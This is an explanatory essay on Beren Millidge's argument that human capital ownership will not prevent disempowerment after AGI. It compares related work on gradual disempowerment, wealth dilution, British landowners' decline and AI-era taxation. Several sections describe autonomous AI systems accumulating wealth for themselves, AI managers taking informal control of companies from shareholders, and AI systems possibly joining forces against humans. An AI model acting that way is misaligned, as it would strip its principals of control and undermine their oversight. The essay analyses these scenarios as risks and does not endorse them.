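# Beren Millidge's "Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment"

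## What the essay claims and what it assumes

"Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment" is an essay about who will own and control the economy once artificial intelligence does most of the work. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, published it on his blog on 12 May 2024. He has written papers on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns, and on how it relates to the algorithm that trains artificial neural networks. He also writes about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

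Millidge argues that even if humans begin with all the capital, under peace and the rule of law, their share of it will dwindle. Capital here means land, factories, data centres and software, and the shares and money that give a claim on them. The essay responds to a more reassuring scenario, in which AI systems take over one kind of work after another until they can do essentially all of it, a stage that researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). This takes years or decades (a "slow takeoff"), so markets and courts keep working throughout. People earn little from work, but they still own the capital. Humanity becomes a class of rentiers, people who live on income from property instead of work, and stays in charge because it owns everything. Millidge grants that this could happen but does not expect it by default.

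In such a future, humanity's share of the world's wealth, the income people live on, and their control over what the economy does need not rise and fall together. A family can get richer every year while its share of total wealth shrinks, or own a large share and have no idea what its companies are doing. Millidge is pessimistic about share and control but mostly optimistic about income.

On 5 January 2025, Millidge reposted the essay to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. He said the debate around another post on the role of capital in an AI future had prompted him. Eight days earlier, L Rudolf L (2024) had argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that capital is about to become far more powerful.

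### Why capital looks like the last source of income

L Rudolf L argues that AI makes capital a more and more general substitute for labour. Someone who wants mental work done today has to hire a person, but with labour-replacing AI they can spend the same money on renting a data centre.

It is currently rather hard to buy talent with money. Rich backers often cannot tell who is good, the best people are few, and many of them care more about a mission than about pay. Samuel Langley had ample funding for his flying machine, but the Wright brothers beat him with the resources of a bicycle shop. AI removes these obstacles. Once one system is shown to work well, anyone with enough chips can run copies of it, and the copies have no artistic vision of their own. So money buys results better than ever, while most people lose the bargaining power their labour gave them. States also lose a motive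 to keep their people educated and contented, because they no longer need such workers to stay competitive. L Rudolf L's best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI, which it defines as machines being able to do every task a worker does with a finite amount of compute. It assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. Some tasks, likely including energy production and logistics, are bottlenecks, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless they grow with it. The economy eventually automates all of these tasks, because a fixed number of human workers would otherwise limit its growth.

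From then on a worker is worth the compute she saves. If a machine needs ten units of compute to replace her, she earns the price of ten units, however large the economy becomes. The jobs that remain purely human, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, pay less than that, since a higher wage would make it worthwhile to automate them. Write $H$ for the compute needed to replicate all human work and $Q$ for the compute the economy has. Then

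$$\text{labour's share of income} \le \frac{H}{Q + H}.$$

Labour gets at most half of all income when machines supply as much compute as human work does, and at most 1% when they supply 99 times as much. Labour's share tends to zero as $Q$ grows.

The limit is clearer than when it would be reached. Restrepo estimates that matching the work of a human brain takes $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second, and that the world's present computing capacity is about $10^{21}$. With eight billion people, compute would have to grow roughly a million-fold to a billion-fold before the ceiling on labour's share fell to 1%. He cites $10^{54}$ as a possible long-run capacity, which is far more than this would require.

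Wages can stay decent even as labor's share of income vanishes. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up no lower than before AGI. He argues that a small group of workers in a zone without AGI could produce as their parents did and earn the old wage. If an efficient economy employs them elsewhere, their work there must be worth at least that much. The argument fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, take seriously the possibility that AGI could leave people with little savings unable to support themselves. They add that capital's share of income may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive.

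Most income will go to the owners of compute, so anyone who wants to keep pace with the economy or have influence in it will need to own part of it. People may also need capital to eat, but it is too strong to conclude that they will.

Scott Alexander, replying to L Rudolf L on his blog Astral Codex Ten, restated the argument in a form that implies those owners will be the people who own capital today, in the same proportions. On his argument, everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same rate of return, so each person's share of total wealth will stay fixed. That would be bad for people who start with little but excellent for humanity as a whole, which owns everything now and would continue to own it.

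### Millidge's thesis and what it rests on

Frozen shares require that all owners earn the same return and that no new owners appear. Millidge expects neither condition to hold. He gives five mechanisms:

- Capital changes its form, so that the most productive assets of the new economy are ones that hardly existed in the old, and owning the old kind brings no automatic claim on them.
- Owners cannot escape this by indexing, that is, by spreading their investment over the whole economy, because most of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders find hard to buy into.
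- Some value leaks to AI systems, since human owners could take the whole gain only through perfect price discrimination, charging each user of their capital the most that user would pay, and nobody knows those amounts in a fast-changing economy.
- Even a small leak compounds, because AI systems reinvest what they keep and rapid growth speeds up the turnover of wealth.
- Ownership gives little control anyway, because managers know more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would also think and act faster.

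Millidge's historical model is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost its dominance.

*Dos Capital* also challenges the frozen picture. It considers a scenario in which AIs and robots multiply without limit and substitute perfectly for human workers, and questions whether inequality among humans is the right worry when nobody has explained why humans would remain the main owners.

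Most of Millidge's assumptions are concessions to his opponents. He assumes a slow takeoff, which gives people time to adapt. He also assumes peace, so nobody takes their property by force, and intact property law, so courts uphold their titles. Finally, he assumes that humans start with all the capital, which is the best position they could start from. If ownership fails to protect them under these conditions, it should fail under worse ones.

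Millidge also assumes that there will be autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that pursue long-term goals, hold resources and transact without acting for a human owner. Without such agents, the wealth that capital owners lose can only go to other people, as it did when landowners lost ground to mill owners. If every AI system works faithfully for somebody, a few founders become extremely rich and many old fortunes fade, but humanity's share stays at 100%. Only the argument about control still holds in that case, since a manager can outmanoeuvre an owner without owning anything.

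Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build such agents. He expects them to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from commercial pressure that gradually gives AI systems more autonomy, and his remedy is to stop AI systems from becoming independent long-term agents at all. AI wealth also fits awkwardly with his assumption about property law, because the law today gives AI systems no property rights. For AI systems to accumulate wealth, either the law has to change or the ownership has to be informal, as when an AI system runs a company and decides what to do with its profits without the shareholders intervening. Informal ownership seems more plausible at first. It also makes losing wealth harder to distinguish from losing control, since the shareholders would still be rich on paper.

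The essay's main argument depends on peace between humans and AI systems, but Millidge acknowledges that this peace is less secure than the argument requires. The more of the gains humans capture, the more reason independent AI systems have to join forces against them, so the only arrangement that would keep humanity's share from falling is also the one most likely to provoke a fight.

Millidge thinks people will probably live much better during the transition than they do now, and those who invest well may see their fortunes grow quickly even as their share of total wealth falls. He expects human political power to outlast human economic power, at least on Earth, and cites the growth of the welfare state as a reason to think governments will share some of the surplus with people who have no part in the economy. The transition would take many decades or even centuries, depending on how tightly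 energy, compute and construction times constrain the AI economy. He leaves open whether humanity survives in the very long run, which he thinks depends on how fiercely AI systems compete and how far they seek the same resources as people.

### The wider argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. They posted the paper to LessWrong on 30 January 2025, less than four weeks after Millidge's repost. Their survey of related work cites him for the point that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology moves fast.

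They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because these systems cannot run without people. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so humans supply most of the work and most of the demand. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. Ideas that destroy the communities holding them tend to die out. Voting and boycotts are the visible means of keeping institutions in line, but much of the discipline comes from this need for people, which disappears once machines do the work better. Firms and governments that hold back from automating lose ground to those that automate, so this can happen without any AI system plotting it.

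Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, even better than before, while their part in economic decisions shrinks and most activity comes to serve AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, either because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that human life requires. Millidge's forecast is almost exactly relative disempowerment.

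The economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' paper has a gap. People can pay for consumption with income from capital as well as wages, so those who owned all the capital could go on spending after the last job disappeared. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection, arguing that by default humans, even if only a small fraction of them, will still own assets that yield a large income. Kulveit and colleagues mention capital ownership as one way people might go on benefiting from growth, but they say little about whether it would last. Millidge tries to answer that question.

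In both accounts, humanity could lose its position without a coup or a sudden leap in AI abilities, and rising prosperity could hide the loss. Millidge's argument about shares, however, depends on AI systems accumulating wealth for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think some systems may in effect come to own themselves, but their argument holds even if every system follows its instructions, because they attribute the problem to the incentives of the institutions that use the systems.

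They also disagree about the state. Millidge expects governments to go on looking after people for some time. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to behave like an oil-rich one, which has less need of its citizens' consent. They warn that using redistribution to repair the economy makes everyone more dependent on that state. Millidge's reasoning is weaker here, because he extrapolates the growth of the welfare state from a period in which states needed healthy and educated workers, and AGI would remove that need. The oil analogy is not decisive either, since Norway stayed a generous democracy after it found oil, although it had been a democracy long before. Kulveit and colleagues are also more pessimistic about the outcome. They regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself and think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

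### Would people simply let it happen?

Neither account gives much weight to human resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička makes this complaint about Kulveit and colleagues and about a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds such gradual scenarios technologically deterministic, because in them technology advances, society declines, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Real societies interpret events and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck over AI in 2023. He adds that a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because the institutions of the United States, the European Union and China differ so much. The expectation of AGI might itself set off what he calls a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough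 to redirect or stop AGI's development.

Part of this is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do consider resistance, and argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, that AI policing could suppress protest, and that countries that hold back will lose ground to those that do not. These pressures may not always overcome resistance, but they do answer the criticism. Jedlička's own cases give them some support, since he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also concedes that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest erupts, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order.

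The criticism applies differently to Millidge, because he assumes peace and does not predict it. He argues that if peace and property law hold, ownership still will not keep humans in charge. Evidence that unrest is likely does not refute that claim. It also does not much help those who expect capital ownership to keep humans in charge, because a revolt against the AI companies would also be a revolt against their shareholders.

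Jedlička's point is strongest on timing. Millidge's mechanisms take decades, and during that time people could still vote and strike and, by Millidge's own account, would keep political power for longer than economic power. A slow takeoff gives the losses time to compound, but it also gives people time to notice and change the rules of ownership. None of Millidge's five mechanisms shows that they would fail to do so.

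## Why owners of old wealth can miss the growth of new wealth

Millidge argues that before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Some plots yielded more than others, but everyone knew roughly how much more, so land was safe to own and easy to understand. Returns on factories and railways varied widely but were often much higher. A mill owner could also put his profits into more mills, while the supply of English farmland hardly grew. People who began with little could therefore overtake rich landowning families.

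A landowner had no automatic claim on this new wealth. To get one, he had to sell or mortgage land, at some cost, and invest the money in businesses he did not understand. Millidge expects AI to create new assets in the same way. His examples include computing power and AI systems themselves, and he thinks many others are very hard to predict.

### What happened to the landowners

Farmland made up about two-thirds of British wealth in 1700. Piketty and Zucman (2013), in *Capital is Back*, estimate that it was then worth four to five years of national income, out of a total of roughly six and a half or seven. By 1914, Britain's foreign assets were worth six times its farmland. By 2010, farmland was under 2% of national capital, according to *Chapter 3 -- The Metamorphoses of Capital*, Toche's lecture slides on Piketty's later book. Piketty and Zucman warn that the early sources are too thin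 for precise comparisons between periods, though independent estimates give the same orders of magnitude.

Broadberry and de Pleijt's *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870* (2021) makes the timing clearer. It leaves out improvements such as farm buildings and adds the land under towns, which gives a lower share for 1700. Its figures are in each year's prices.

| Year | Land (£ million) | National wealth (£ million) | Land's share |
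|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 199 | 463 | 43.0% |
| 1750 | 310 | 611 | 50.7% |
| 1800 | 851 | 1,623 | 52.5% |
| 1850 | 1,290 | 3,490 | 37.0% |
| 1870 | 1,371 | 5,632 | 24.3% |

Land's share of national wealth was higher in 1800 than in 1700, so a landowner looking at his position a few decades into the Industrial Revolution had no cause for alarm. Over the next seventy years, that share fell by more than half. Land gained about 60% in value during that time, but all other wealth grew more than fivefold.

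These are figures about land, and a landowner could in principle have bought other things. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, collect evidence on the owners. Of the 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 leaving more than a million pounds, 95% were landowners. Of the 273 who died as millionaires between 1900 and 1939, 7% belonged to the landed elite. That is a fall from about 180 people to about 19, so by the twentieth century the very top of the class had shrunk in absolute terms too. (Some of the missing families may have sold their land and stayed rich.)

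The decline had two stages. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, and landowners as a class fell behind only relative to industrialists. Rents then fell 27% by 1910, taxes added to the pressure, and families with old debts sold land on a scale that the historian David Cannadine compares with the Norman Conquest. The first stage fits Millidge's optimism about income during the transition to an AI economy. The second is a reason for caution, because a class that has already fallen behind is badly placed when its income also comes under threat.

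### Why they did not buy in

It is odd that the landowners lost, because they had money when credit was scarce, and in most economic models with poor credit markets the rich profit first from a new opportunity. Only 2.3% of the founders of large British industrial firms between 1750 and 1850 came from the peerage and gentry. About 85% came from the middle class, which was a little under 30% of the population.

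Doepke and Zilibotti explain this with a model in which parents shape two traits in their children, patience and the taste for leisure, to suit the lives they expect them to lead. An artisan earns little as an apprentice and much more as a master. In their simulation, his income is 1.0 in the first half of his working life and 2.0 in the second, while a labourer's is about 1.4 in both. Patience benefits someone who earns most of his income late, so artisans teach their children thrift. The heir to an estate receives steady rents and has plenty of free time, so his parents teach him to enjoy music and fox hunting.

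Each trait makes the matching occupation more attractive to the next generation, so the classes grow more different over time even if they began identical. In the model, this happens only if credit markets are weak. If artisans could borrow freely against their later earnings, they could spend evenly over their lives, and patience would benefit them no more than anyone else.

The difference matters little for centuries, until a new technology rewards saving and effort. In the simulation, the artisans start investing at once and soon overtake the landowners, who never invest. The artisans' success later works against them, because their descendants can live on capital and acquire the landowners' taste for leisure. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about a declining merchant family.

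The historical evidence fits the model reasonably well. Landowners bought few government bonds and little East India Company stock, although the urban middle classes were buying both. They borrowed heavily against their estates, mostly to pay for consumption, and one observer claimed in 1847 that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. Younger sons, who had no estate to manage, also avoided business. In a sample of Cambridge graduates, most of them from landowning families, none went into banking or business before 1850.

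A social norm against trade would also produce much the same behaviour, and Doepke and Zilibotti concede that the two explanations are difficult to tell apart. The law mattered too, since most large estates were entailed, so their owners could not sell or divide them.

This history supports Millidge's case mainly by showing that owning the old capital does not bring ownership of the new. The landowners may still have been able to buy into the new wealth, since even shopkeepers and clergymen were buying bonds and shares that the landowners turned down. If they lost mainly because they preferred spending to investing, people today could avoid the same outcome by investing.

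Still, outsiders could not buy into many of the best opportunities. Early factories needed little capital and grew on their owners' savings and profits. Landowners who got involved in industry typically leased out a site or a mill for a regular payment, so the gains from growth went to the tenant.

Many households today are in a similar position to the landowners, without having chosen it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. This is usually the home they live in, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. As of 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares, while the richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold.

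### The heirs who are still rich

When Millidge reposted his essay, one reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Others replied that this counts only the survivors, such as the British dukes who kept their estates, and overlooks the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. The British peerage is also an unusually small group to judge by. England and Scotland had 322 peers when they united in 1707, while Spain had 722,000 nobles in 1768, and few of their descendants can be living on land rents today.

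The point about survivors is fair, but the French and Chinese cases do not support Millidge's claim much, because those families lost their position through revolution and he assumes peace. Britain is the better test, and there the objection and his claim can both be true, since a family may keep a comfortable fortune while its class loses control of the economy. Millidge thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago. Nobody in the exchange had figures on what happened to the typical landed family.

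### Can an investor own the whole economy?

Millidge argues that indexing, which would spare owners from having to pick the right assets, is hardest when they need it most, because the growth is then in new firms. The best of these firms may hardly need outside money, because they can grow on their own profits. When they do raise money, the founders get good terms because people with the right skills are scarce and investors are plentiful.

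In *Earnings Growth*, Bernstein and Arnott (2003) found that share prices and dividends grew about 2% a year more slowly than the economy in the twentieth century. Their explanation is that new enterprises account for much of economic growth but add nothing to the earnings of existing companies.

An index fund buys new companies once they list, but this does not restore the investor's share of the market. Suppose the stock market is worth 100 and an investor owns 1% of it through a fund. When a new company worth 5 lists, the fund sells a little of everything else to buy some of it at the market price. The investor's holding is still worth 1, but the market is now worth 105, so her share has fallen to about 0.95%.

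A gap of 2% a year is large over a lifetime, but its effect on an investor depends on how much of her dividends she reinvests. Suppose the economy grows at 3% a year, share prices rise at 1%, and companies pay 4% in dividends. An investor who spends all her dividends will have about 14% of her original share of the economy after a century. If she reinvests half of them, she keeps pace, and if she reinvests them all, she pulls ahead. Indexing can therefore preserve her share despite the 2% dilution, but not if she lives off the whole return. That is a serious problem if all of humanity lives off capital, with no wages to fall back on.

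The dilution could get worse if companies stay private for longer. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US non-financial corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, which they attribute mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explains them to the public may give them away. A good part of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand very fast by taking customers from established ones. These small firms are usually still private at that stage, so the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors.

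There are partial ways around this. A listed company can hold a stake in a private one, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and AI may make it cheaper to value intangibles or to pool small savings. The 19% is a crude measure of what ordinary investors miss, since a private firm may be an old family business rather than a start-up.

Investors who buy into a company late can miss much of its growth. Suppose an AI company first sells shares to the public when it is already worth $1.5 trillion. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $15 billion has made a hundredfold gain, minus any dilution from later share issues. Someone who buys at the public sale would need the company to reach $150 trillion to match that gain.

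Late access is still worth something if the shares keep rising. The cost of building AI also weakens part of Millidge's argument. Leading AI companies need enormous computing power and have raised many billions of dollars from investors. To raise that much, a company has to sell a large part of itself to people who already have capital, which the websites and apps Millidge has in mind did not have to do.

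### When the founders are themselves property

The winners of past technological revolutions have all been people, so the evidence shows that particular owners lose ground in a revolution, but it cannot show that humanity as a whole does.

Trammell and Patel go further and argue that full automation would end this turnover. New fortunes have diluted old ones because gifted founders could demand a large share of their companies in return for talent that nobody else could own. If the founder were an AI system, that share would go to the system's owner. Entrepreneurs would become "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". The fastest-growing investments would still be open mainly to large private investors, so the rich would keep earning higher returns than everyone else.

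On this view, the early owners keep almost everything. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income figure might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening unless governments tax capital heavily.

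Millidge could accept much of this as an account of what happens among people. Fortunes might change hands quickly while the technology is new and then stay with their owners. But he cannot accept that all the owners would be human. His first two mechanisms do not rule that out, because they explain why established owners miss part of the growth without explaining who gets it.

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that if humans can make AI systems that are both competitive and loyal, the better comparison is an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital also had the same percentage of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would have had no reason to fall behind.

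In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Millidge to argue the reverse, that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital because they will be better informed than people. But a well-informed AI system that works for a human owner uses its knowledge on the owner's behalf. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on his premise that some AI systems will hold wealth for themselves.

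If that premise is true, Trammell and Patel's reasoning begins to support Millidge's argument. They expect the future to belong to those who start out richest, save the most, balance growth against the risk of ruin, and can bind themselves to keep doing so. Of these advantages, only starting rich favours humans. An AI system has no household to support and need not develop a taste for leisure, as the heirs to a fortune might. Trammell and Patel also note that committing an AI to a policy may be much easier than committing a person to one.

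## How a small leak of value compounds, and what taxes could return

Millidge expects AI systems that start with nothing to get their first wealth from the gains on human-owned capital, because the owners cannot price discriminate perfectly. Even if they could, they would keep all the gains only if they had a monopoly on something that independent AI systems need.

### Why owners cannot charge for everything

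Suppose three AI-run firms each want to rent one unit of capital, such as a block of computing power for a year. With it they could earn 100, 70 and 30. Only one owner has capital to rent, and each unit costs her 20 to supply, including the ordinary return she could get elsewhere.

| Price | Firms that rent | Owner's gain | Firms' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for everyone | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| 70 for everyone | 2 | 100 | 30 |
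| 30 for everyone | 3 | 30 | 110 |
| 100, 70 and 30 separately | 3 | 140 | 0 |

The best single price is 70. It earns the owner 100 and leaves 30 with the first firm, which is 23% of the surplus. Perfect price discrimination, charging each firm the most it would pay, would earn her 140, but she would have to know what each firm could make and stop the third from renting on behalf of the first. If she had competitors, the owners would undercut each other until the price fell to 20, and the firms would keep the whole 140.

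Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close to taking all of their tenants' surplus. Harvests were fairly predictable and depended more on the land than on the farmer, so any tenant would pay about the same for a given plot. A very good year might leave a tenant with some savings, but he had little to invest them in while the landlords held all the land. Factories produced far more per acre than farms. Landlords competing with each other could charge an industrialist only the market price for land, and he kept the rest. Even a cartel would have had to guess what he could afford, because only he knew how well a particular site would suit his factory.

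Owners don't need separate prices when their customers are alike. In the farming case, if all three firms could earn 100, owners could take the entire surplus by charging a single price of 100. AI systems are easy to copy, and copies with the same information would have similar earning power. Leakage therefore requires some AI systems to have information or abilities that others lack. Such differences are plausible while the economy is changing fast, but they may not last.

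Owners have other ways to narrow the gap. Loyal AI systems of their own would help them judge what each firm could afford. An owner can also ask for a percentage of profits, as start-up investors do. If she charges 20 plus 90% of anything each firm earns above that, she makes 126 and leaves the firms 14, provided she can trust their accounts.

Some of the surplus that owners don't capture will go to human consumers. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the growth from railways benefited people who bought and sold goods that trains carried more cheaply, not the railways' owners or engineers. AI-run firms that compete for customers would also have to cut their prices. Lower prices would raise people's real income without making any AI system richer, but would do little for humanity's share of capital. If most economic activity came to serve AI operations, as in the future Kulveit and colleagues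 describe, lower prices would mostly benefit AI buyers.

### How fast the human share shrinks

Millidge argues that even a tiny leak of value to AI systems would eventually dilute the established owners of capital. If AI systems get 1% of the value in one round of growth, they own 1% of the capital in the next. They then earn a return on that capital and also receive another share of the new value. He calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" for established owners to keep their position unless they capture 100% of the gains. He thinks they probably capture less than 50% today, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, a few "economic generations" would dilute them almost entirely.

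At 1% a round, the human share takes 69 rounds to halve, while at 50% it takes one. Millidge does not say how long a round lasts. A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not taken from his essay, measures the decline against economic growth instead. Humans start with all the wealth. All wealth grows at the same rate, whoever owns it, but a fraction $L$ of the gains on human wealth goes to AI owners. By the time total wealth has grown by a factor $G$, human wealth has grown by only $G^{1-L}$, so

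$$\text{human share} = \frac{G^{1-L}}{G} = G^{-L}.$$

The share halves when $G$ reaches $2^{1/L}$.

| Leak | Growth in total wealth before the human share halves | Growth in human wealth by then | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold | 47 | 5 |
| 10% | about 1,000-fold | about 500-fold | 230 | 26 |
| 1% | about $10^{30}$-fold | about $6 \times 10^{29}$-fold | 2,300 | 260 |

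Millidge is right that any constant leak eventually drives humans' share of wealth towards zero, but growth may end first if the leak is small. Restrepo's figures for present and possible long-run computing capacity imply that it could grow about $10^{33}$-fold. If wealth grew in proportion, a 1% leak would still leave humans with 47% of it at the end, while a 10% leak would leave them with 0.05%.

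Human wealth rises in every row of the table. Even with a 50% leak, people are twice as rich when their share has halved. Millidge's forecast that humanity will grow richer while its share shrinks is therefore consistent, at least until people have to compete with AI owners for something scarce, such as land or energy.

The size of the leak is hard to estimate. Millidge gives no data for his 50%, and the newcomers who diluted established owners in the past, including those behind Bernstein and Arnott's gap of about 2% a year, were human. A leak to AI owners depends on how much human-owned capital independent AI systems use and how much of the gains they keep. If they used all of it and kept 23% of the gains, the human share would halve after roughly twentyfold growth. If they used a tenth of it and still kept 23%, the leak would be 2.3%, and halving would take about ten trillionfold growth.

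These figures assume that AI owners' wealth grows no faster than anyone else's. That is optimistic for humans, who have to live on their capital once wages are gone. Suppose the leak is 1%, but people spend half of the gains they keep while AI owners reinvest everything. The human share then halves when total wealth has grown about 95-fold, instead of $10^{30}$-fold. If people spend a tenth of their gains, it halves when total wealth has grown about a billionfold. In these cases, the leak matters mainly because it gives AI owners, who save more, their initial capital.

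High returns would make thrift easier. Spending 3% of one's wealth each year uses up all the gains when capital earns 3%, but only a tenth of them when it earns 30%. People might not keep their spending to 3%, though, since the English landowners mortgaged their estates to spend more.

### What it takes to hold a share

A government could offset the leak by taxing AI-owned wealth and giving the proceeds to people. Suppose that a fraction $T$ of the gains on AI-owned wealth returns to humans as capital, and go back to the assumption that everyone's wealth otherwise grows at the same rate. The human share falls until the amount leaking out equals the amount coming back, and it settles at

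$$\frac{T}{T+L}.$$

With a leak of 10% and taxes that return 10%, humans keep half of all wealth indefinitely. With a 50% leak and the same return, they keep a sixth. Humans can therefore keep a lasting share despite a leak if some wealth steadily flows back to them, whereas Millidge's argument suggests that the leak must be zero.

If people spend the tax proceeds rather than keep them as capital, the tax still slows the growth of AI wealth, but it stabilises the human share only if it is larger than the leak. With a 10% leak, a 20% tax would hold the human share at half if people spent the proceeds and at two-thirds if they kept them as capital. If the tax were 10% and people spent the proceeds, it would only slow the decline.

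In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model an economy in which an AI entity already owns all the capital. The entity spends part of the output on its own goals, the government taxes the rest, and people live on the tax revenue. Whatever the government takes now is no longer there to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4% a year, regardless of the AI entity's goals.

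The tax applies to the capital itself as well as the year's gains. If capital grows by 20% a year before tax, a 4% rate takes about a quarter of the gains and lets human income grow by about 15% a year. For people who are less willing to wait for a much richer future, Korinek and Lockwood put the best rate at about 11%, which provides more income at first but slows its growth to about 7% a year.

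People in this model have a rising income but own nothing. Korinek and Lockwood set the tax to maximise human consumption over time, which can be done without humans recovering any of the capital. This only works if a government can keep collecting the tax from the owner of the whole economy.

### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel want a heavy, steeply progressive global tax on capital to limit inequality among people. The same tax could apply to an AI system that had built up a large fortune.

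Capital is hard to tax because it moves, and they expect full automation to make it more mobile. An investor does not have to ship her machines abroad, since she can build the next ones there. A low-tax country would take around a decade to end up with twice as much of her capital as a high-tax one at a 5% return, but a year at most at a 100% return. Rapid depreciation also speeds the shift, and the specialised chips that run AI lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. Robot factories do not need skilled workers nearby, and some might operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

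Governments can pressure tax havens today because they have few people and therefore small economies. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on American payments to banks that hid American customers. In an automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined, and such threats would no longer work on it. Land cannot move abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

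Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that a worldwide tax agreement would stop capital from moving to low-tax countries but would not make people save. Suppose savers require a 4% return after tax. If governments take half of all capital income, investments have to earn 8% before tax, so investors build fewer machines until the return rises to 8%. Workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. The more easily machines replace workers, the more the capital stock shrinks. The same conditions that make capital accumulate in Trammell and Patel's account therefore also shift the burden of the tax onto wages.

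Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to keep accumulating without limit. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, capital must keep earning at least 33% a year before depreciation, even as more of it accumulates. If it earns less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income and many people still living on wages.

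His objection is strongest for that long transition. Once wages are a negligible part of income, a tax can hardly reduce them further, and its main drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. Albrecht's savers can also enjoy their money now instead of investing it, an option an AI owner may not have. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the AI entity reinvests the same fraction of its after-tax resources at any tax rate, though that result depends on the particular preferences they give it.

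Taxing consumption doesn't discourage saving, and Korinek and Lockwood recommend it for as long as people do most of the consuming. But it would raise nothing from an AI owner that reinvests everything, the kind that dilutes the human share fastest. Trammell and Patel mention another possibility, a minimum spending rate like the 5% of assets that American foundations must spend each year. Applied to AI owners, it would directly reduce their advantage in saving. They might get around it by counting research as spending, a loophole that Trammell and Patel foresee for rich people.

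### Token taxes, basic income and basic capital

Several proposals from 2026 would tax the use of AI instead of its ownership. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process and that providers bill for. Cloud companies would check the token counts, and the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, even if it has no AI companies of its own.

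One common objection is that providers decide how to divide text into tokens and could reduce the count. Another is that prices per token have fallen so fast that a fixed charge would soon be either crippling or trivial, though a percentage surcharge largely avoids this problem. A more serious limitation for Millidge's scenario is that Irwin and colleagues exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment, so an AI-run firm that bought computing power to expand would pay nothing. They also deal only with the period when humans are still the main consumers.

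Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka give another reason to expect little from token taxes in the long run in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). In their framework, production needs hardware and instructions for running it, and either people or AI can supply the instructions. Once AI can supply all of them, software becomes plentiful and hardware limits growth. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of compute, robots and other physical capital, and AI software earns a vanishing share. A token tax could reduce inequality at first, but its tax base would shrink relative to the economy.

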